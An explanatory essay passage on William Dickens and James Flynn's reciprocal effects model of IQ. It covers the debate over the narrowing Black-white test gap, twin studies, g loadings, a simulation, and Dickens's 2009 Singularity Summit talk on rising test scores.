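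### The gap between Black and white Americans

The model makes an environmental explanation of the racial gap possible, but it can't show that the explanation is true. In 2006 Dickens and Flynn looked at a more direct question, whether the gap was changing. Earlier studies had mostly compared different tests or unrepresentative samples. Dickens and Flynn, in *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap*, used nine samples on which publishers and the US military had standardized four major tests. They set the average for non-Hispanic white Americans at 100 each time, so any rise in the Black average meant a narrower gap. It rose in every comparison for people under 25:

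| Test | Period | Gain in points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler, children | 1972–1989 | 1.51 | 0.089 |
| Wechsler, children | 1989–2002 | 4.16 | 0.320 |
| Wechsler, adults under 25 | 1978–1995 | 3.22 | 0.189 |
| Armed Forces Qualification Test | 1980–1997 | 3.62 | 0.213 |
| Stanford-Binet | 1985–2001 | 1.79 | 0.112 |

Dickens and Flynn pooled the data, adjusted for age and test, and estimated a gain of 0.184 points a year, or 5.5 points between 1972 and 2002, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 7. They had too few people over 25 to estimate that group's gain reliably.

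The gap was much wider among older children and young adults. In 2002 the estimated Black average was 95.5 at age 4 but 84.5 at age 23. The gain since 1972, however, was 5.5 points at both ages. Dickens and Flynn calculated that a rise in mixed marriages and changes in who identified as Black could explain less than half a point of this gain, and attributed the rest to environment.

In *The Totality of Available Evidence Shows the Race IQ Gap Still Remains*, Rushton and Jensen (2006) objected that Dickens and Flynn had left out at least four tests with smaller gains. The Wonderlic showed a gain of 2.4 points between 1970 and 2001, and another test showed a loss of 1 point. They said that standardization samples rarely include the most disadvantaged children in inner-city schools, and that the 5.5-point gain came from extending a trend beyond the data. By averaging the early and late scores,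 they got a gain of only 3.44 points, and they put the true gain between zero and 3.44. They also cited Jensen's earlier finding that the gap grows with age, although their 2005 review had argued against the model on the grounds that it does not.

Dickens and Flynn (2006), in *Common ground and differences*, replied that a simple average treats a gain over 16 years as if it had taken 30. Three of the four tests covered only 16 or 17 years, so this answers the 3.44-point estimate well. The children's Wechsler test, the only one to cover all 30, showed a gain of 5.67 points. They also pointed out that the military had designed its sample to measure ethnic groups accurately, and that the tests they left out had the same sampling problems as the others and more. In their view, even those tests supported their estimate of the gap in 2002.

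They conceded that the timing of the gains was "problematic". The gap therefore fairly clearly narrowed among young people, but it is less clear how much of the change took place between 1972 and 2002.

The widening with age fits the reciprocal effects model, in which a disadvantage builds up over time. It doesn't settle the argument about causes, because Jensen attributed it to genetic influences that get stronger as people grow older. The narrowing is harder to reconcile with a fixed genetic gap, although it doesn't by itself show what causes the remaining difference. Dickens and Flynn later took a stronger position in *Group differences in IQ are best understood as environmental in origin* (Nisbett, Aronson and colleagues, 2012), a joint statement with Turkheimer and four other psychologists.

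### Tests on twins

Dickens's work with Turkheimer and Christopher Beam tested the feedback more directly. If small differences in ability lead people into different environments, twins who grow up together should become less alike in ability. A slightly more able twin might get more encouragement from teachers, for instance, and then pull further ahead. Beam and Turkheimer had explored this process within families in *Phenotype–environment correlations in longitudinal twin models* (2013).

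Two years later, Beam, Turkheimer, Dickens and a fourth colleague looked for it in the Louisville Twin Study (*Twin Differentiation of Cognitive Ability Through Phenotype to Environment Transmission*, 2015). They used IQ scores from 278 pairs of identical twins and 288 pairs of fraternal twins, tested up to eight times between the ages of 4 and 15.

The team compared two statistical models. In the standard one, genetic and environmental influences carry over from one age to the next but don't affect each other. The other adds feedback, a path from a child's IQ at one age to the child's environment at the next. The team estimated this path only from the fraternal twins, because identical twins have no genetic differences that could lead them into different environments. The model with feedback fitted the scores better.

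This supports the part of the theory that concerns individuals, but a better fit doesn't prove that feedback caused the twins to diverge. The researchers inferred the environments from the pattern of scores instead of measuring them. The children also took different tests at different ages, and many scores were missing, probably not at random. The study could not test the social multiplier, which concerns changes in a whole group's average.

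In *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2014) compared identical twins with each other to rule out genetic differences. They studied 1,890 pairs, tested five times between the ages of 7 and 16. Differences in reading ability within a pair predicted later differences in intelligence, including on nonverbal tests. Genes can't explain this, so it suggests that one skill can improve others, as the theory requires. But differences in how much the twins read did not explain the result. This is some evidence against the most obvious version of the feedback, in which good readers become more intelligent because they read more.

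Evidence on social class also fits the model. *Intelligence*, a 2012 review by Nisbett, Aronson, Dickens, Flynn and others, reports that the heritability of IQ varies significantly by class. Tucker-Drob, Briley and Harden (2013) argue that genetic influence grows with opportunity because children with more opportunities can more easily find experiences that suit them. In the simplified model, reducing the feedback from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers heritability from 80% to 65%.

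Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. Matthews and Turkheimer (2017), in *Flynn, the Age-Table Method, and a metatheory of intelligence*, call the step from basketball to IQ "obvious, if hard to prove". Gargus and Haier (2026), in *Polygenicity and GxE Interactions Do Not Imply Biological Arbitrariness*, put more weight on genes. They note that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for fraternal twins raised together, and that adopted children's IQs become less like those of their adoptive parents as they grow up. In their view, links between genes and environment amplify genetic effects rather than replace them.

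Dickens and Flynn would agree that genetic effects are amplified, and their model predicts both of these patterns. It is still unclear whether the effects of lasting outside changes are amplified in the same way, and this is hard to determine from correlations between relatives in ordinary circumstances. In 2001 Dickens and Flynn suggested testing people's IQs before and after a drastic change of environment, such as time in jail or in a restrictive cult.

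## Rising test scores and the 2009 Singularity Summit talk

In October 2009 Dickens presented this research at the fourth annual Singularity Summit, held on October 3 and 4 at the 92nd Street Y in New York. The host, the Singularity Institute (2009), described itself in a press release as a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies. Myers (2009), in the Forbes report *Machine Intelligence*, explained the Singularity as the point when technology advances so fast that machine intelligence merges with human intelligence and surpasses it. More than 800 people attended, most of them to hear about computers, and a weekend ticket cost $498. The main attraction was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would overtake people by 2029. In the program that Kittross (2009) posted before the conference, Dickens was scheduled to speak at 5:55 on the first evening,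 just before Kurzweil.

### The talk

Dickens called his talk "Cognitive Ability: Past and Future Enhancements and Implications". The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose archive page, *Singularity Summit*, lists an audio recording of the talk but no transcript. Two attendees wrote about the talk. Ari Schulman live-blogged it for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, and the science blogger Razib Khan gave it a few sentences in *Singularity Summit 2009*. Both accounts are short and second-hand, but the first half of the argument closely matches the slides of *What is g?*, a talk Dickens (2007) had given to education researchers.

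According to Schulman, Dickens began by defending IQ tests, saying that an IQ score predicts a person's success better than any other measure, including parents' income. In his 2007 slides, Dickens made a similar claim about 16-year-olds in a long-running US survey, and put the correlation between IQ and school performance at 0.6 or higher. A correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two thirds of the variation in school performance unexplained.

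Dickens then said that IQ seems hard to change. Children gain quickly when they move from foster care to an adoptive family or start intensive schooling, but the gains disappear by adulthood. Countries, however, have made large and lasting gains. Americans' scores had been rising for about six decades, much more in fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) than in learned skills such as math.

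He argued that environment could explain most of this rise. He said that training in a particular area adds gray matter to the brain, which raises overall intelligence. He added that as the world becomes faster and more virtual, people think more and their abilities grow. He concluded that cognitive enhancement is already here, whereas Kurzweil looked forward to brain implants that would extend people's memories. Neither Schulman nor Khan records any claim by Dickens about machine intelligence.

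The step about gray matter is the weakest part of the argument. In *Labor market economist studies changes in IQ*, published two months before the Summit, Dickens gave the example of people who gain gray matter in the relevant parts of the brain when they learn to juggle. He thought long-time taxi drivers might also gain it in the part that stores maps. These examples suggest that practice can change an adult's brain, but the changes are local, and learning to juggle wouldn't be expected to improve someone's algebra. Dickens had a better explanation of how one skill could improve others, which he had worked out in answer to an objection about g.

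### Are the gains real?

g is the general factor inferred from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the simplest method of measuring it, researchers give many people a set of tests and find the weighted average of the results that captures as much of the variation in all of them as possible. A test's correlation with that average is its g loading.

Tests with higher g loadings tend to have higher heritability and show larger gaps between Black and white Americans, but they don't reliably show larger gains over time. Rushton, Jensen and others therefore doubted that rising scores reflect a real rise in ability. Dickens (2007) reviewed the evidence in *What is g?*, a draft paper with the same title as the slides, and found it somewhat mixed. Two studies had found strong correlations between loadings and gains, but most had found weak ones, and Rushton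 had found a negative one.

The objection makes sense if g is a real ability that all the others depend on. Gottfredson (2009), in *Practical Meaning of Human Cognitive Differences*, took this view at an Oxford symposium a few months before the Summit, saying that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together because they share the same core. If so, a real improvement should show up most on the tests with the highest g loadings. At a workshop the day before the symposium, Gottfredson (2009), in *4 Decisions in Promoting Cognitive Enhancements*, had assumed that enhancement would mean improving the brain's physiology, not training it. Dickens thought that training had already enhanced mental abilities.

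He argued, again using basketball as an example, that g could exist without a shared core. If height, speed and coordination were unrelated in young children, tall children would still tend to play more basketball, and so would fast ones. All of them would practice shooting, dribbling and passing, so these skills would become correlated. A statistician could then calculate a "basketball g", even though no single physical trait produced it.

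The draft paper turns this into mathematics by extending the reciprocal effects model to several abilities. Each ability has its own genetic and outside influences, which are independent of those on the other abilities. Let $x_i$ be the level of ability $i$ that these influences would produce without any feedback, measured from the population average. People with higher abilities spend more time in demanding environments, which develop all their abilities. Once this feedback has run its course, a person's level of ability $i$ is

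$$m_i = x_i + k f_i \sum_j c_j x_j$$

Here $f_i$ is how much a demanding environment develops ability $i$, $c_j$ is how much ability $j$ helps a person enter such an environment, and $k$ increases with the strength of the feedback. The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it acts as a general factor. Abilities with a high $f_i$ depend more on this factor and have higher g loadings, at least if outside influences vary equally for every ability.

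For example, if there are two abilities and $k f_i c_j$ is always 0.5, then $m_1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $m_2 = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two final abilities have a correlation of 0.6.

If discrimination keeps a group out of demanding environments, its members lose most on the abilities those environments develop most, which are also the abilities with the highest loadings. A purely environmental gap can therefore follow the pattern that Jensen and others took as evidence of a genetic gap.

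Gains over time would follow the same pattern if people spent more time in the same environments, but the demands of those environments can also change. Dickens imagined a new basketball rule that doubled the length of games and barred players who left the court from returning. People might play more and improve at everything, but their endurance would improve most, whatever its loading had been before. They would still be better players, especially under the new rules.

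### The simulation

For his April 2007 talk, Dickens simulated a population with four abilities and seven activities. Six of the activities are kinds of work, ranging from technical and professional to unskilled, and the seventh is inactivity. Each activity has a fixed demand for each ability. For example, technical and professional work has a demand of 0.70 for quantitative skill and 0.40 for memory, while unskilled work has demands of 0.01 and 0.10.

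Dickens gave pairs of identical twins the same genetic influences but separate random environments. The twins' abilities determined how they divided their time among the activities, and the activities then changed their abilities. He repeated the cycle, with new random influences each time, until the population's statistics stabilized, which took fewer than 20 rounds.

By then the abilities correlated with one another at between 0.33 and 0.58, and the heritability of g was 71%. People more than one standard deviation above average on g spent nearly all their time in technical and managerial work, while those more than one standard deviation below spent less than 15% of theirs.

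Dickens also simulated a minority group with less access to demanding jobs, and a population in which more people had such jobs and the jobs' demands had shifted. The last two columns of the table give the results:

| Ability | Correlation with general factor | Heritability | Gap between groups | Gain over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | .82 | .67 | .48 | .52 |
| Spatial | .81 | .63 | .45 | .40 |
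| Verbal | .76 | .57 | .40 | .50 |
| Memory | .64 | .42 | .32 | .51 |

The gap, in standard deviations of the majority group, has a correlation of 0.98 with the first column. The gains have a correlation of about −0.4 with that column, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only four abilities. Real data are broadly similar, with a strong relationship for the racial gap and a weak one for gains.

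The simulation shows only that the environmental account is possible. Gains that don't follow the g loadings can still be real, and a gap isn't necessarily genetic just because it follows them. But Dickens chose how the demands of jobs shifted, so the mismatch between gains and loadings comes partly from his own assumptions.

The same is true of heritability in the draft paper. If outside influences vary equally for every ability, all abilities are equally heritable. To match real data, Dickens had to assume that outside influences vary more for the abilities that demanding work uses least. He suggested this might be true of memory, because people use it in all kinds of activities, but he didn't test the idea. He also granted that some biological traits may affect several abilities at once, in which case g would come partly from biology and partly from feedback.

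### More demanding jobs

Dickens thought that if environments had become more demanding, the main reason was work. In Northeastern's August 2009 article, he said that far more people had professional, managerial and technical jobs than a century earlier, and that daily problem solving had increased "enormously". He believed this shift was connected to the rise in IQ.

This would help to explain why scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose a lot while scores for arithmetic and vocabulary stalled. The draft paper, following Flynn, points out that calculators and computers reduced the need for routine arithmetic while a changing economy increased the demand for people who could solve new problems.

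More demanding jobs can't directly explain why children's scores rose too. They may have had an indirect effect, if schools began preparing children for such work or if parents with such jobs raised their children differently.

There is some direct evidence that work affects adults' thinking. Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, followed American men for ten years and found that complex work made them more intellectually flexible, and that more flexible men moved into more complex work. Dickens and Flynn later proposed the same kind of feedback for IQ, which is not the same as intellectual flexibility.

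Retirement is another test, because it removes the demands of work. Dickens said that people's IQs generally dip when they retire, but that failing health or something else might be responsible. Rohwedder and Willis (2010), in *Mental Retirement*, dealt with this problem by using differences in pension rules between the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Pension rules affect when people retire but don't depend on any one person's health. Rohwedder and Willis concluded that early retirement worsened the memory of people in their early sixties.

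Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, studied Americans whose employers had offered them incentives to retire early. They found that retiring had no clear effect on white-collar workers' cognition and, if anything, improved that of blue-collar workers. If demanding work keeps people sharp, white-collar workers should lose the most by retiring, so this result counts against Dickens's explanation. The evidence about retirement is mixed and supports his view less strongly than the evidence about complex work does.

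### Economic growth and recent trends

Dickens also told the Summit about unpublished data that, according to Khan, suggested a correlation of 0.70 between economic growth and IQ gains. If the data compared countries, differences in growth would statistically account for about half of the variation in IQ gains. Khan doesn't say how many countries or years the data covered. With 14 countries, as in Flynn's 1987 study, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.90.

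Even a precise correlation between economic growth and IQ wouldn't show which causes the other. Growth could raise IQ by creating demanding jobs and paying for better schools and food. Higher ability could also speed up growth by making workers more productive, or better public health could help both. Under Dickens's model, one would expect growth and IQ to influence each other.

In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined studies from 31 countries. They concluded that prosperity helped to explain why some abilities had risen more than others, but they attributed the overall trend mainly to other causes. Fluid ability had risen by about 4 points a decade and learned knowledge by about 2. Adults had gained more than children, as one would expect if work contributed to the gains. The overall rise had slowed in recent decades.

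Scores have fallen in some places. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied the test scores of Norwegian military conscripts. Average scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and declined among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't explain it.

In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) studied nearly 400,000 American adults who took tests online between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning and in two kinds of pattern problems, but rose in mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers, so the changes could partly reflect who chose to take part.

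The Norwegian results support Dickens's view that environment can change a whole population's IQ. They fit less well with his suggestion at the Summit that a faster, more virtual world keeps making people more intelligent, because Norwegian life presumably didn't become slower or less virtual after the 1990s. His model allows for a decline, since feedback would magnify a harmful change as much as a helpful one, but it doesn't predict when a decline will happen.

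### Schulman's and Khan's doubts

Schulman wondered during the talk whether Dickens would come back to his earlier point that gains fade. In the reciprocal effects model, that point applies only to gains from temporary help.

However, Dickens already knew that one test of this idea had gone badly. In *What is g?*, a July 2008 talk to specialists in psychological measurement, Dickens (2008) described his early work with Turkheimer on differences between identical twins. In the simplest version of the model, an environmental advantage that one twin happens to get should fade over time. But Dickens reported, on a slide that read "BUMMER!", that at least 80% of the environmental variation in data on older Swedish twins was permanent and nearly all the rest was measurement error.

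He responded with a new model in which young people change environments often but move less as they find ones that suit them, and luck in their last few moves affects them for life. Late adolescence and early adulthood might then matter more than early childhood. This would make lasting gains from demanding jobs more plausible, but his results from the model were preliminary.

Schulman also asked whether the skull has room for much more gray matter. More may not be needed, because practice might change how the brain uses its space without making it bigger. Maguire and colleagues (2000), in *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The back of it was larger in London taxi drivers than in other people, but the front was smaller. Human ability presumably still has some limit, and even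 in Dickens's model gains level off unless the environment keeps getting more demanding.

Khan questioned what policy could do, even if IQ differences arise largely because genes and environments are correlated. "What are you going to do about it?" he asked. "We don't live in Stalin's USSR." A free society can't assign people to environments or easily stop them from choosing ones that suit their abilities. But average scores rose for decades without such controls. In Dickens's simulation, the gap between groups comes from unequal access to demanding jobs, and a government can remove barriers to those jobs without telling anyone where to work.
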